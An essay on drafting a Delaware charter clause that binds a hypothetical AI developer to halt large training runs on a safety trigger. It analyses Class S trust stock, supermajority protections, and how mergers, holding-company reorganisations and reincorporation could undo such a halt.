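In the synopsis of Senate Bill 313, the Delaware General Assembly describes section 122(18) as covering contract terms even if they are not "referenced as a fact ascertainable in" the charter. An opponent of the ruling could cite this phrase because it suggests that the drafters thought a charter could refer to a contract's terms in this way. A company whose charter already has such a reference could make this argument in its defence, but those drafting a new charter don't need to take the risk.

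The founders' original sentence mostly passes the test in Seavitt, since the rule is in the charter and only the notice is outside it. Its weak point is still the undefined word "inadequate", whose meaning a court would have to look for in the trust's own documents. The sentence also has a practical gap, because Example AI could split one large run into two smaller ones. The first revision deals with both faults:

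> The Corporation shall not start or continue any Large Run while the Safety Trust has in effect a written notice that [TECHNICAL TRIGGER] has occurred. A "Large Run" is a training run of more than 10^26 operations, counting together all training that contributes to the same model.

The founders' technical advisers should fill the blank. The wording could name an event or a finding by a named person. It should not refer to "the Corporation's safety policy, as amended from time to time", because the board could then change the halt by changing the policy. If the test is several pages long, the founders can attach it to the charter and file the whole document.

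### A general article or special stock

The revised sentence still depends entirely on the trust, because training continues if nobody sends a notice. The founders can reduce that risk by splitting the halt between a general charter article, which binds the company whoever its stockholders are, and a special share, whose rights belong to its holder.

The original charter can create the share, or it can give the board "blank check" authority to create it later by filing a certificate of designations, which becomes part of the charter. In Seavitt, Laster pointed out that the certificate must itself state the stock's rights. A certificate that gave the trust "the rights described in the Safety Agreement" would repeat N-able's mistake.

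A veto works well as a right attached to a share because someone has to decide whether to use it. The holder can consent, refuse or attach conditions, and the company complies with a refusal by not going ahead. Holding the share also makes the trust a stockholder, so it could sign a separate halt contract under section 122(18).

A duty to stop training fits less well in the terms of a share. If Example AI owed the duty only to the holder of one share, the holder could waive it, and the duty might end if the company bought the share back. Blank-check authority may not cover such a duty either. It lets a board define the rights of a class of stock, and a duty that applies no matter who holds the stock does not seem to be one of those rights.

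Stock terms can impose duties on a company, such as paying a fixed dividend, and the holders of that stock will usually demand the dividend because they want the money. But a safety trust has no such incentive to insist on a halt, and it may face strong pressure to waive one.

Anthropic's charter uses special stock, though for a different purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, lists the company as a Delaware corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company amended its charter to create Class T stock for an independent trust with five trustees. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, this stock has no economic rights but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The charter also has a general purpose clause, which in the versions Willison (2026) quotes, up to 2024, commits the company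 to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Neither term is a mandatory training halt, because the trust acts by choosing directors and the purpose clause names no event that stops training. Another article might go further, which only the full charter can show. That seems unlikely, since thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

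Anthropic's filing also shows why a halt should not depend entirely on one share. The company's seven founders control a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. If the entity that holds the share includes fewer than three of them for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the share without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The filing also covers the possibility that someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtains the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

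Example AI can build in similar protection by putting the duty to stop in a general article and giving the trust a veto over restarting:

> Article 9. Each time [TECHNICAL TRIGGER] occurs, the Corporation shall stop every Large Run within 48 hours and shall not start or resume any Large Run for 90 days.
>
> Article 10. The Corporation shall issue one Class S share, to the Safety Trust. After the 90 days in Article 9, the Corporation shall not start or resume any Large Run until the holder of the Class S share consents in writing to ending the halt.

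The definition of a Large Run does not change. If the trigger is an event, the halt now begins whether or not the trust notices the event. If the trust later ceases to exist and the company cancels the trust's share, Article 9 still imposes a 90-day halt on Large Runs, but the company does not face a ban that nobody can lift.

Under this version, the trust no longer decides when a halt begins, so Example AI might deny that the trigger has occurred, and a court might have to settle the question while the run continued. The founders could reduce that risk by filling the blank with a finding by a named testing body. The halt would then again depend on an outside organisation doing its job, though not necessarily the trust.

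### Naming the limit on the board

Articles 9 and 10 restrict "the Corporation" and do not mention its directors. That wording is probably enough to restrict the board, because section 141(a) requires only that the charter provide otherwise and does not prescribe a form of words. In Seavitt, N-able's consent rights also nominally bound the company, but Laster treated them as restrictions on the board because the board would otherwise have made those decisions.

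An express statement is still worth including. Like many charters, N-able's repeated the statutory rule that the board manages the company, and Laster cited that passage as support for the board's authority. If Example AI's charter contains the same sentence, its board could argue that the two provisions conflict and that the court should read the halt narrowly. The founders can answer that in advance:

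> This Article and Article 10 limit the powers of the Corporation and of its board of directors, as sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law permit. They prevail over any other provision of this certificate that gives the board power to manage the Corporation's business. They do not transfer any power of the board to the holder of the Class S share.

The last sentence is for the trustees, who would prefer to have a veto without taking on a director's duties. It shows what the founders intended, which would help a trust that only gave or refused consent. But a court would look at what the trust does, so the sentence would not help trustees who began telling Example AI which models to train.

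The founders should also avoid softer wording that many boards would prefer, such as "the board may suspend any Large Run if the trigger occurs". This wouldn't constrain the board, which can already suspend a run, and it would let a contract with an investor block the halt.

### Denying the power to make contrary contracts

Suppose a large investor in Example AI asks for a stockholder agreement barring the company from suspending a training run without the investor's consent. If the charter said only that the board "may" suspend runs, the agreement would probably be enforceable, because a charter term that merely empowers the board does not override a contract under section 122(18).

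Article 9 is stronger because it uses "shall". Under the section 122(18) proviso, an investor could not enforce a promise to keep training during the 90 days. But a contract can undermine a halt without requiring a forbidden run. The investor might ask for $500 million each time Example AI stops a run, or for a promise not to tell the trust about accidents. Either term is less clearly contrary to Article 9, which does not mention payments or reports.

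As a solution, the synopsis suggests stating in the charter that the corporation "lacks the power and authority" to make any of the contracts that section 122(18) allows, or only specified types of them. Laster wrote in July 2024 that no charter yet contained such a term because the section was new.

A complete denial would be simple to write, but it would bar Example AI from signing a separate halt contract with the trust as a stockholder and from granting the ordinary consent rights that investors often expect. The narrower option is better because the founders only need to block contracts that interfere with the halt.

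The term should also cover contracts with people who own no stock. Example AI would make these under the general power in section 122(13), and the section 122(18) proviso does not apply to them. For example, a customer might pay in advance for a new model and demand a penalty if a halt delays it. A charter term may not defeat every claim by a customer who knew nothing about it, but Example AI's directors and lawyers would know from it not to sign such a contract.

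The founders can't remove all financial pressure this way. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Some of those payments are due even if Anthropic doesn't use the machines. A similar contract at Example AI would not conflict with the halt, because the company could stop training and keep paying, but it would make each day of a halt expensive. Banning such contracts in the charter might leave the company unable to obtain chips.

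The founders should adopt the charter term before Example AI signs its main investment and supply contracts. If the company has already promised an investor a payment for each halt, adding the term later may not free it from that promise, and the investor could claim damages.

### The finished clause

With these changes, the model clause reads:

> **Article 9. Training halt**
>
> 9.1 Each time [TECHNICAL TRIGGER] occurs, the Corporation shall stop every Large Run within 48 hours and shall not start or resume any Large Run for 90 days.
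>
> 9.2 A "Large Run" is a training run of more than 10^26 operations, counting all training that contributes to the same model.
>
> 9.3 This Article and Article 10 limit the powers of the Corporation and of its board of directors, as sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law permit. They prevail over any other provision of this certificate that gives the board power to manage the Corporation's business. They do not transfer any board power to the holder of the Class S share.
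>
> 9.4 The Corporation lacks the power and authority to make any contract, with a stockholder or anyone else, that would (a) require it to start, continue or resume a Large Run in breach of this Article or Article 10, (b) require any person's consent before it stops a Large Run, (c) penalise it for complying with this Article or Article 10, or (d) prevent it from telling the holder of the Class S share that [TECHNICAL TRIGGER] has occurred.
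>
> **Article 10. Class S share**
>
> 10.1 The Corporation shall issue one Class S share, to the Safety Trust. The share carries no right to dividends and no vote, except where this certificate or the law provides one.
>
> 10.2 After the 90 days in section 9.1, the Corporation shall not start or resume any Large Run until the holder of the Class S share consents in writing to ending the halt.
>
> 10.3 The holder may not transfer the Class S share except to a successor trust with the same purpose. The Corporation may not redeem the share while the Safety Trust or such a successor exists.

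Section 9.4(b) is consistent with the trust's veto because the trust's consent is needed only to restart training. Section 10.3 keeps the share from passing to an investor who would consent to everything, and it lets Example AI cancel the share once the trust and any successor no longer exist.

The 48 hours and 90 days are illustrations, like the 10^26 operations. A company that needs longer to save its work safely could allow more time to stop. A longer fixed halt would depend less on the trust's judgment, but it would do more harm if the trigger was a false alarm. The clause binds only Example AI, so the founders need further wording to cover subsidiaries and mergers.

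## The votes needed to adopt the halt and to repeal it

Articles 9 and 10 bind Example AI only once they are in the charter on file with the Delaware Secretary of State. Including them on the day the founders form the company takes one signature. Adding them later takes a board resolution and a stockholder vote under section 242 of the DGCL, and the company can remove the halt by the same procedure.

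### Three times to adopt the halt

An incorporator signs and files the original charter, so a halt included in it needs no vote. Laster describes later buyers' consent as implicit, because they accept the charter by buying stock. Until the company receives payment for stock, however, section 241 lets the directors amend the charter, and so remove the halt, without anyone else's approval.

Once a company has issued stock, section 242(b) requires three steps:

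1. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment, declares it advisable and calls for a stockholder vote.
2. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power approve the amendment.
3. The company files a certificate of amendment with the Secretary of State.

Stockholders cannot start a charter amendment. Laster quotes Williams v. Geier, a 1996 Delaware Supreme Court ruling, for the rule that they "may not act without prior board action". The required vote is a share of all outstanding voting power, so not voting has the same effect as voting against the proposal. A company also cannot create an easier procedure, such as approval by the board alone, according to the Seavitt opinion on the Delaware Courts website.

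While Example AI is private, its stockholders can normally approve an amendment by signing a written consent, so founders with a majority of the votes could finish the process in a day. But outside investors usually buy preferred stock, which often carries a right to veto charter amendments, and an investor who invested expecting rapid progress may refuse to approve a halt.

After a public offering, a company that wants to amend its charter usually has to send every stockholder an explanation of the proposal and hold a meeting. Many companies therefore rewrite their charters shortly before the offering, while they have few stockholders to ask. Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, did this and added a rule requiring two-thirds of the voting power to change certain articles, according to the opinion in Gunderson v. Trade Desk.

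The founders would do best to include the halt at incorporation or, failing that, before any investor obtains a veto. A later amendment binds even the stockholders who voted against it, but Laster points out that they consented, at most, to the rules for changing the charter. Those stockholders are more likely to sue than people who bought their shares knowing about the halt.

### When a class of stock votes separately

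Example AI's ten-vote and one-vote shares normally vote together. As Chief Justice Seitz (2024) explained in Fox/Snap, section 242(b)(2) gives a class a separate vote if an amendment would adversely change its "powers, preferences, or special rights." A class with very few votes can then block an amendment that everyone else supports.

Fox Corporation and Snap amended their charters to protect officers from damages claims for breaching the duty of care. Holders of their non-voting Class A stock argued that they were entitled to a class vote because the amendments took away their power to bring those claims. According to Justia's *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that the ability to sue was a general right of all stockholders and not a power that the charter gave to one class.

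Adopting the halt should not require a class vote of the stockholders whose shares carry one vote each. The halt may lower the value of their shares, but it restricts the whole company and leaves the rights of each class unchanged.

The Fox and Snap ruling could also make the halt easier to repeal. Suppose Example AI deletes Article 9, which contains the duty to stop training, but keeps Article 10, which describes the safety trust's Class S share. The trust would argue that its veto over restarting training is worthless if no halt can begin. The company would answer that Article 9 never gave the Class S share any rights and that Article 10 is unchanged. The trust has a better argument than the Fox and Snap stockholders had, because its veto is a class right in the charter, but it could still lose. The founders should give the trust an express vote on changes to both articles.

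The board can sometimes use blank-check authority to create the trust's share without a new stockholder vote, but only if that authority covers the share's rights. STAAR Surgical's board gave its chief executive preferred stock with extra votes after he guaranteed the company's debts. In 1990 the Delaware Supreme Court held the extra votes void because the charter did not list voting rights among the rights the board could grant.

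Laster thinks that case would be decided differently after the Moelis appeal, because a charter could have authorised the votes, making them voidable rather than void. A safety trust would still not want to defend its veto in court during a halt. The founders can avoid the problem by mentioning voting rights in the blank-check term. Laster also doubts that special stock can carry promises requiring the company or its board to act. The board might therefore be able to create the trust's veto by itself, but adding Article 9 would require a stockholder vote if it was not in the original charter.

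### Why the halt can never be permanent

Delaware law does not allow the founders to make Article 9 impossible to repeal. The pension fund raised this question in the Moelis appeal as the "Dead-Hand Problem", its name for one difference between contracts and charters. Changing a contract requires the consent of everyone who signed it, unless the contract provides otherwise, so the Moelis agreement would last until Partner Holdings agreed to change it. The fund argued that no charter term could have done the same.

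In Goosehead, Laster agreed with the fund on this point. Section 242 ensures that a company can always amend its charter, and section 251 lets it change the charter in a merger. The legislature can also change the DGCL, which forms part of every Delaware charter.

He cited four legal opinions from early 2026, written for Labcorp, McDonald's, General Dynamics and Fortinet, for the view that an "irrepealable" provision would be invalid. These opinions have limited weight by themselves because they appear in correspondence with the SEC about stockholder proposals, and the SEC's staff did not check their reasoning. From November 2025, the staff would assess only requests to exclude a proposal as improper under state law, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Announces It Will Not Weigh In on Most Company Decisions*. It received none that season, according to the firm's *SEC Fully Withdraws from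 Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* (2026). But the opinions agree with the statute, and nothing in the Moelis appeal contradicts them.

A charter can still make repeal extremely difficult. The Fortinet opinion accepts that a company may require a supermajority (more than a simple majority) or a separate class vote. Laster writes that a charter can require "even unanimity". He concludes that a company can effectively prevent charter amendments without one stockholder's consent, and he calls this a "facsimile" of the Dead-Hand Problem.

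His decision to approve the Goosehead settlement did not depend on this passage, so another judge need not follow it. But the statute supports it well. Section 102(b)(4) allows a charter to require a larger vote than the DGCL does for "any corporate action", whether the vote is by all stockholders, one class or the directors. A unanimity rule at a listed company would be the riskiest version, because some stockholders never vote, so the rule would in practice make the halt permanent.

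### Counting the votes at Example AI

Suppose Example AI's founders own 10 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors own 90 million shares with one vote each. The founders have 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 52.6%, although they own a tenth of the shares. The trust's Class S share adds nothing to the total, because it votes only where the charter or the law gives it a vote.

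The founders can pass any ordinary charter amendment with their own votes once the board has proposed it. If the directors refuse to propose one, the founders can usually replace them. The founders could therefore adopt the halt over the objection of every other investor and repeal it a year later in the same way.

| Protection in place | Legal basis | What the founders need to repeal the halt, besides a board proposal |
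|---|---|---|
| None | Section 242(b)(1) | Only their own votes |
| Two-thirds rule | Sections 102(b)(4) and 242(b)(4) | About 26.7 million votes from other investors |
| Trust veto | Sections 102(b)(4) and 242(b)(2) | The trust's vote, whatever the other stockholders want |
| Promise not to propose repeal | Section 122(18) | The trust's release from the promise, or a breach of contract |

### A two-thirds rule

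A two-thirds rule raises the number of votes needed from just over 95 million to about 126.7 million. The founders would then need about 30% of the other investors' votes. Under a three-quarters rule they would need about 47%, and under a 90% rule about 79%.

The founders can adopt a two-thirds rule with their own 52.6%, because the DGCL does not require a supermajority to create one. Removing it takes a two-thirds vote, because under section 242(b)(4) a charter term that requires a larger vote than the statute does can be changed only by that larger vote. Without section 242(b)(4), the founders could delete the two-thirds rule by a simple majority and then delete the halt the same way.

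The two-thirds rule offers no protection while the founders own all the voting stock, and little while they hold at least two-thirds of the votes. If they have 100 million votes, they fall below two-thirds only when other investors hold more than 50 million. A founder who promises early investors that the rule makes the halt secure is therefore overstating its protection at that stage.

A two-thirds rule also protects the halt from the other investors if the founders sell shares. In many companies, a ten-vote share becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it. If Example AI's shares work this way, the founders lose their majority after selling about 910,000 shares, and the other investors could then repeal a halt that lacked the two-thirds rule. With the rule, the founders could sell more than 5.2 million shares, over half their holding, and still have the third of the votes they need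 to block repeal.

Section 102(b)(4) also allows a charter to require the votes of more directors than the statute does. Example AI could require all five directors to approve a proposal to repeal the halt, so that one dissenter could stop it. This protects the halt if the board is divided, but not if the founders can replace the dissenter.

Public investors may press the company to drop a two-thirds voting rule. According to Glass Lewis' *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*, stockholder proposals in the 2026 season addressed supermajority rules, among other governance subjects. The founders will probably have to defend the rule even in years when the halt is not at issue.

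### A veto for the trust

Whether a two-thirds rule prevents repeal depends on how investors feel at the time. If Article 9 stops a $300 million training run, many of the people who own the other 90 million shares will want the run to resume, and the founders need fewer than a third of those shares' votes to repeal the article. A trust with a class vote can veto repeal even if every other stockholder wants it.

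The founders can combine the two protections in a new article:

> **Article 11. Amendment**
>
> 11.1 The Corporation shall not amend or repeal Article 9, Article 10 or this Article, or adopt any provision of this certificate inconsistent with them, without (a) the vote of two-thirds of the voting power of all outstanding stock entitled to vote, and (b) while the Class S share is outstanding, the vote of its holder as a separate class.

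The words "or this Article" stop the company from removing the trust's veto first. Section 242(b)(2) would probably give the trust a class vote on that change anyway, because it would take away a special right of the Class S share. Without the phrase "any provision inconsistent with them", the company could leave Article 9 in place and add an Article 12 that exempts its next model. Trade Desk's charter contains similar wording, but the Court of Chancery held that the charter's two-thirds rule did not apply when the company became a Nevada corporation, according to *Chancery Interprets Charter and DGCL to Allow Reincorporation in Nevada* (2024). Article 11 does not yet cover reincorporation in another state or mergers.

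The veto depends on the trustees, who may give in to pressure, and on the trust, which may run out of money and close. If Example AI then cancels the Class S share, the two-thirds rule is the only protection left, which is a good reason to have both the rule and the veto.

### A promise not to propose repeal

Since stockholders cannot vote until the board has declared an amendment advisable, Example AI could also protect the halt by promising not to take that first step. Section 122(18) lets it make such a promise to the trust as a stockholder:

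> The Company shall not submit to its stockholders any amendment or repeal of Article 9, 10 or 11 of its certificate of incorporation without the prior written consent of the Safety Trust.

On Laster's reading of the Moelis appeal, a charter could require the same consent, so the proviso in section 122(18) should not defeat the company's promise not to propose repeal without it. The words "without the prior written consent" matter because, if the company promised never to propose repeal, an opponent could argue that the contract was making a charter term irrepealable, which no charter can do.

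The promise is still weaker than the veto, because the directors may decide that their fiduciary duties require the company to break it. The trust would then have to persuade a court to stop the vote. But if the company ignored the trust's vote under Article 11, the amendment would lack an approval that the charter requires.

The company and the trust can also cancel the promise without telling anyone. The promise makes most sense as a temporary measure for a company that has a halt in its charter but cannot yet get the votes for Article 11. It also gives the trust earlier warning, since the company would have to ask for the trust's consent before calling a stockholder vote.

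### What the Cloudflare and Meta cases add

In 2026, stockholders of two large technology companies challenged plans that would let founders sell shares without losing control. Both cases are relevant to what founders with a majority can do to a charter, though neither concerns a limit on a company's business.

The founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, owned stock with ten votes a share. Their voting power had fallen from 60% in 2021 to 50.3% in June 2026, and they were on course to lose their majority by December. The company planned to replace each of their ten-vote shares with an ordinary share and a nine-vote preferred share that had almost no economic value. It also planned to give every stockholder new non-voting shares. The founders could then have sold their stakes down to as little as 2% and kept control, according to lawsuits described in Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s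 Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026).

Cloudflare's founders had enough votes to approve the plan. Only about 16% to 18% of the voting power outside their group supported the parts that went to a vote, according to National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare*. On 16 October 2026, Laster issued a preliminary injunction blocking the plan until the case is decided. One lawsuit had claimed that the charter required a two-thirds vote on one proposal, but the company denied this, according to Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Proxy filing summary*.

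The injunction was based on the directors' conduct. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (2026) explains that under section 144 of the DGCL, which the legislature revised in 2025, most transactions with a controlling stockholder avoid a full fairness review if an informed, disinterested committee or the disinterested stockholders approve them. Cloudflare had used a committee that met 18 times, but Laster found a reasonable probability that the committee had not acted in good faith. It had pursued only the structure that one founder said he "loved", hired an expert it knew favoured such structures, and exchanged auto-deleting messages even though it expected a lawsuit.

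The outcome may change on appeal. Rutz (2026), in *Del. Judge Backs Cloudflare Appeal Over Founder Control*, reports that the Court of Chancery allowed Cloudflare to seek immediate review of whether an older test for directors' good faith survives the 2025 revision. According to a 12 November headline listed by Columbia Law School, the appeal has gone ahead.

Meta's case is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, its board approved a plan to distribute non-voting shares, which would let Mark Zuckerberg sell up to half his stake over time while keeping control, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. He has about 61% of the votes. Investors sued, alleging that he had unduly pressured the board, and Meta agreed not to issue the shares before or during a trial that starts on 19 April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder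 lawsuit*. The charter changes creating the new class could still take effect on 19 January, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg's Billion-Dollar Scheme*.

Cloudflare shows that Example AI's founders could face a claim that they used their votes to benefit themselves, even if a majority of the votes favors the charter amendment. The halt by itself should be fairly safe from that claim, because it costs the founders as much per share as it costs anyone else and does not help them sell their shares or stay in control.

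That changes if the founders own part of a rival that would gain from the halt, or if they choose the trustees and so keep a veto after selling their stock. A two-thirds rule also benefits them slightly, because they can block repeal with a much smaller holding. This power covers only one subject, so it is far milder than Cloudflare's plan, but a hostile stockholder would probably mention it.

The trust's veto would protect the halt whether or not the founders keep control, so protecting the halt would not require a Cloudflare-style exchange of shares to preserve their majority, though the founders might argue that it does. If they propose such an exchange anyway, they should keep it separate from the vote on the halt and leave a disinterested committee free to refuse it.

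### If the halt proves to be a mistake

The argument for a strong lock is that pressure for repeal will be greatest once the halt has stopped something valuable. Stockholders bear the cost of the delay, while much of the danger from a badly controlled model falls on people who have no vote at Example AI. A halt that stockholders can remove when it becomes expensive gives those people little protection.

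The founders may have written a bad rule. Article 9 imposes a new 90-day halt each time the trigger occurs. If the trigger turned out to be harmless and occurred every three months, Example AI could hardly train large models. Competitors without a halt would continue, and one of them might hire Example AI's engineers and rent its chips. The trust could agree to amend the rule, but trustees who took the job to prevent disasters may be slow to admit that the trigger was badly chosen.

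A strong lock can also preserve a halt that is too weak. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the definition of a Large Run will miss them, and section 11.1 would let just over a third of the votes block a correction. The founders can fix this with an exception:

> 11.2 Section 11.1 does not apply to an amendment that only lowers the number of operations in section 9.2 or lengthens the 90-day period in section 9.1.

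Exempting specific, named changes is better than exempting anything that "strengthens" the halt, because the company and the trust could disagree about which changes strengthen it.

The founders could guard against a trust that wrongly refuses repeal by letting holders of 90% of the voting power override it. In the example, that would take the founders' votes and about 71 million of the other 90 million. The override would help if the trustees were corrupt or unreasonable, but it would also release the company from the halt in the situation the founders feared most, when nearly everyone with a financial interest wants to resume training and only the trust objects. Near-unanimous support for repeal would probably reflect the expense of the halt, so it would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

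An expiry date seems better. The trust's veto could end after ten years unless the stockholders renewed it, with an extension if a halt was in progress then. Example AI would have to live with a mistake for up to ten years, which is a long time in AI development, and a board that disliked the halt could wait for the veto to expire. But the date would not depend on how much money the company was losing, and the founders could choose a shorter period if they had less confidence in the trigger.

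## Mergers, moves to another state and subsidiaries

Article 11 requires two-thirds of the votes and the safety trust's agreement to repeal the halt by amending Example AI's charter. But the founders could instead merge the company into a shell, turn it into a Nevada corporation or hand its training to a subsidiary. A merger or a move normally requires a board resolution and a majority of the votes, which the founders have, and creating a subsidiary requires no stockholder vote.

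### Merging into a company with a different charter

Section 251 of the DGCL lets the boards of two companies agree on a merger, which the stockholders of each then adopt by a majority of the outstanding voting stock. According to the Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, the agreement may rewrite the surviving company's charter "in its entirety". The other company ceases to exist, and its charter lapses. Example AI's founders could therefore create a shell whose charter has no Articles 9 to 11, merge Example AI into it and give the shell the old name. The shell would have the same staff, chips and models but would not be bound by the halt.

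The trust would call this a repeal and claim the right to a class vote under section 242(b)(2). Its main obstacle is the doctrine of independent legal significance, under which a merger that satisfies section 251 is valid even if section 242 would have required another vote to reach the same result. Section 251 does not generally require a class vote.

A court used the doctrine to decide a dispute over Time's purchase of Warner Communications in 1989. Time had bought about half of Warner's common stock for $70 a share and planned to acquire the rest by merging a Time subsidiary into Warner. BHC, a company controlled by Chris-Craft Industries, owned 15.2 million Warner preferred shares, which the merger would exchange for Time preferred stock. Warner's charter required a two-thirds vote of BHC's class before the company could "amend, alter or repeal" a charter term to that class's detriment.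 Time and Warner accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the exchange would harm BHC.

In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (Del. Ch. 1989), Chancellor Allen held that BHC, a preferred stockholder, had no class vote on Warner's merger. The merger would amend Warner's charter, but only to remove stock that no longer existed. The harm to BHC came from the exchange of shares under section 251. The charter also required a class vote to "alter or change" the preferred stock's rights. Allen noted that this wording closely followed section 242(b)(2), which does not reach mergers, and reasoned that expert drafters would not have copied it if they had wanted to cover mergers. The charter also gave BHC a vote on a few specified mergers, which suggested that it had no vote on others.

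Nine years later, Avatex, a company in poor financial health, created a shell named Xetava. The next day it announced that it would merge into the shell, which would then take the name Avatex. The merger would convert Avatex's preferred stock into about 73% of the shell's common stock, although the preferred stockholders claimed their shares held all the company's remaining value. Holders of two-thirds of one series of the preferred stock had to approve any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

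In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Court of Chancery, which had followed Warner and denied the vote. Chief Justice Veasey rejected Avatex's argument that the phrase covered only mergers that Avatex survived with an amended charter. In a consolidation, all the old companies disappear into a new one, so Avatex's reading would have given the word "consolidation" no effect. Veasey held that the merger would repeal the old charter by making it a "legal nullity".

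The preferred stockholders had also argued that the Warner merger had a real business purpose, while Avatex's was a device to strip their rights. The court declined to consider this and relied only on the added phrase. The trust therefore could not claim a vote just by showing that Example AI's shell served no other purpose, though it might still sue over the directors' conduct. Veasey set out the consequences of three kinds of wording for future drafters:

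| What the charter gives the class | Class vote on a merger |
|---|---|
| A vote on amendment, alteration or repeal | No |
| The same, adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Yes, if the merger changes or repeals the charter and harms the class |
| A vote on any merger | Yes |

Article 11 currently uses the weakest wording. The trust does have one argument that BHC lacked. Section 11.1 applies even if the change harms no one, so it should not matter whether any harm comes from the amendment or the exchange of shares. But Veasey did not limit the rule to provisions that require harm, and the founders can avoid the dispute by adding a few words.

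Even with the Avatex phrase, a merger could keep Articles 9 to 11 and pay the trust $1 for its Class S share, leaving nobody to exercise the veto over restarting training. The Avatex stockholders conceded that their clause gave them no vote on a merger that paid them in cash. Section 10.3 stops Example AI from redeeming the share, but Allen cited an earlier ruling that a cash-out merger is not a redemption. The founders therefore need to give the Class S share a vote on any merger that cancels it.

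That vote would also help with mergers that don't require a stockholder meeting. Under section 251(h), a bidder for a listed company can complete a merger without a meeting only if it first obtains the percentage of each class that the charter would otherwise require to approve the merger. Section 267 lets a partnership or other unincorporated owner merge with a company if it holds at least 90% of each class entitled to vote on the merger. The trust would own the only share in its class, so a bidder could use neither method without the trust's agreement.

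### A holding company that needs no vote

Section 251(g) lets a board put a new holding company above the existing one without asking stockholders, unless the charter expressly requires a vote. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2020 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2020) describes the steps, which at Example AI would be:

1. Example AI creates a subsidiary, Example Holdings.
2. Example Holdings creates its own subsidiary, which merges into Example AI.
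3. Every share in Example AI becomes a share in Example Holdings, which now owns Example AI.

The holding company's charter must match the old one in almost every respect. Example Holdings would therefore have Articles 9 to 11, and the trust would hold a Class S share in it. But "the Corporation" in those articles would now mean Example Holdings, which trains no models.

Until 2020 the operating company also had to keep its old charter terms. National Law Review's *2020 Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware* (2020) reports that the legislature removed this requirement on 16 July of that year. Richards, Layton & Finger explain that terms written for a widely held company often make little sense for a wholly owned subsidiary. That is true of most charter terms, but removing the requirement also means Example AI could drop the halt from the charter of the company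 that trains the models.

The operating company's new charter must still require a vote of the holding company's stockholders for any act that would have required stockholder approval at the old company, and the vote required must be the same. The trust could argue that this preserves its veto, because section 10.2 requires a stockholder's consent before training restarts. That argument seems good for the veto, but it does not protect the 90-day halt in section 9.1, because the halt is a prohibition that no stockholder can waive, and the board could remove it on its own.

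### Becoming a Nevada or Texas corporation

Section 266 lets a Delaware corporation convert into a corporation of another state. It remains the same entity, with the same property and debts, but under new founding documents. According to Morris Nichols' *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law in 2022*, the legislature reduced the approval needed for a conversion from every stockholder to a majority. The board must now approve and recommend the conversion, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must vote for it. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2023 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* describes a similar reduction for moves outside the United States.

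Under section 266(k), if a company incorporated before 1 August 2022 has a charter term restricting mergers, that restriction also applies to conversions unless the charter provides otherwise. A company incorporated since then has to mention conversions in its charter for the restriction to cover them. Section 266(k) does not extend terms that restrict only charter amendments, like the two-thirds rule that did not stop Trade Desk's move to Nevada.

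Courts are unlikely to block a move merely because it helps the people who control the company. Tripadvisor's board decided to convert the company from a Delaware corporation to a Nevada one. According to Stradley Ronon, a law firm, controlling stockholder Gregory Maffei supported the move, while the vast majority of the minority stockholders voted against it. Minority stockholders sued, arguing that Nevada law would reduce the defendants' exposure to lawsuits. The Court of Chancery held that the defendants would have to prove the move entirely fair, a demanding standard under which a judge examines both the process and the terms.

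The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Maffei v. Palkon* on 4 February 2025. Justice Valihura applied the deferential business judgment rule instead. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Business Judgment Rule Applies* quotes her view that the effect of Nevada law on unspecified future actions was "too speculative" to count as a special benefit for the defendants.

National Law Review notes that this deference applies only if the company is not moving to avoid an existing or threatened lawsuit, or with a specific transaction in mind. Holland & Knight (2025) compares the rule to how courts treat charter amendments that shield directors from damages. Courts scrutinize those amendments more closely if the company adopts them during a dispute than on a "litigation-clear" day.

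If Example AI moved to Nevada two years before any trigger occurred, the trust would probably have no case under Maffei. It would have a better case if the company moved a week after the halt stopped a $300 million training run, because the founders would then have a specific purpose for moving. But stricter review normally requires a benefit that the controlling stockholders do not share with other stockholders, and resuming the run would raise the value of every share. The trust would need to show a more personal benefit, such as a bonus that the founders would lose if the run stayed stopped.

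After the move, Articles 9 to 11 survive only if the company copies them into its new founding document. If the move happened during a halt, the trust could cite section 266(h), under which the old corporation's "duties" remain attached to the new entity. The company would answer that this provision protects creditors and others it owed something, and does not preserve its former internal rules. A separate halt contract with the trust is safer, because section 266(e) expressly preserves obligations the company took on before it converted.

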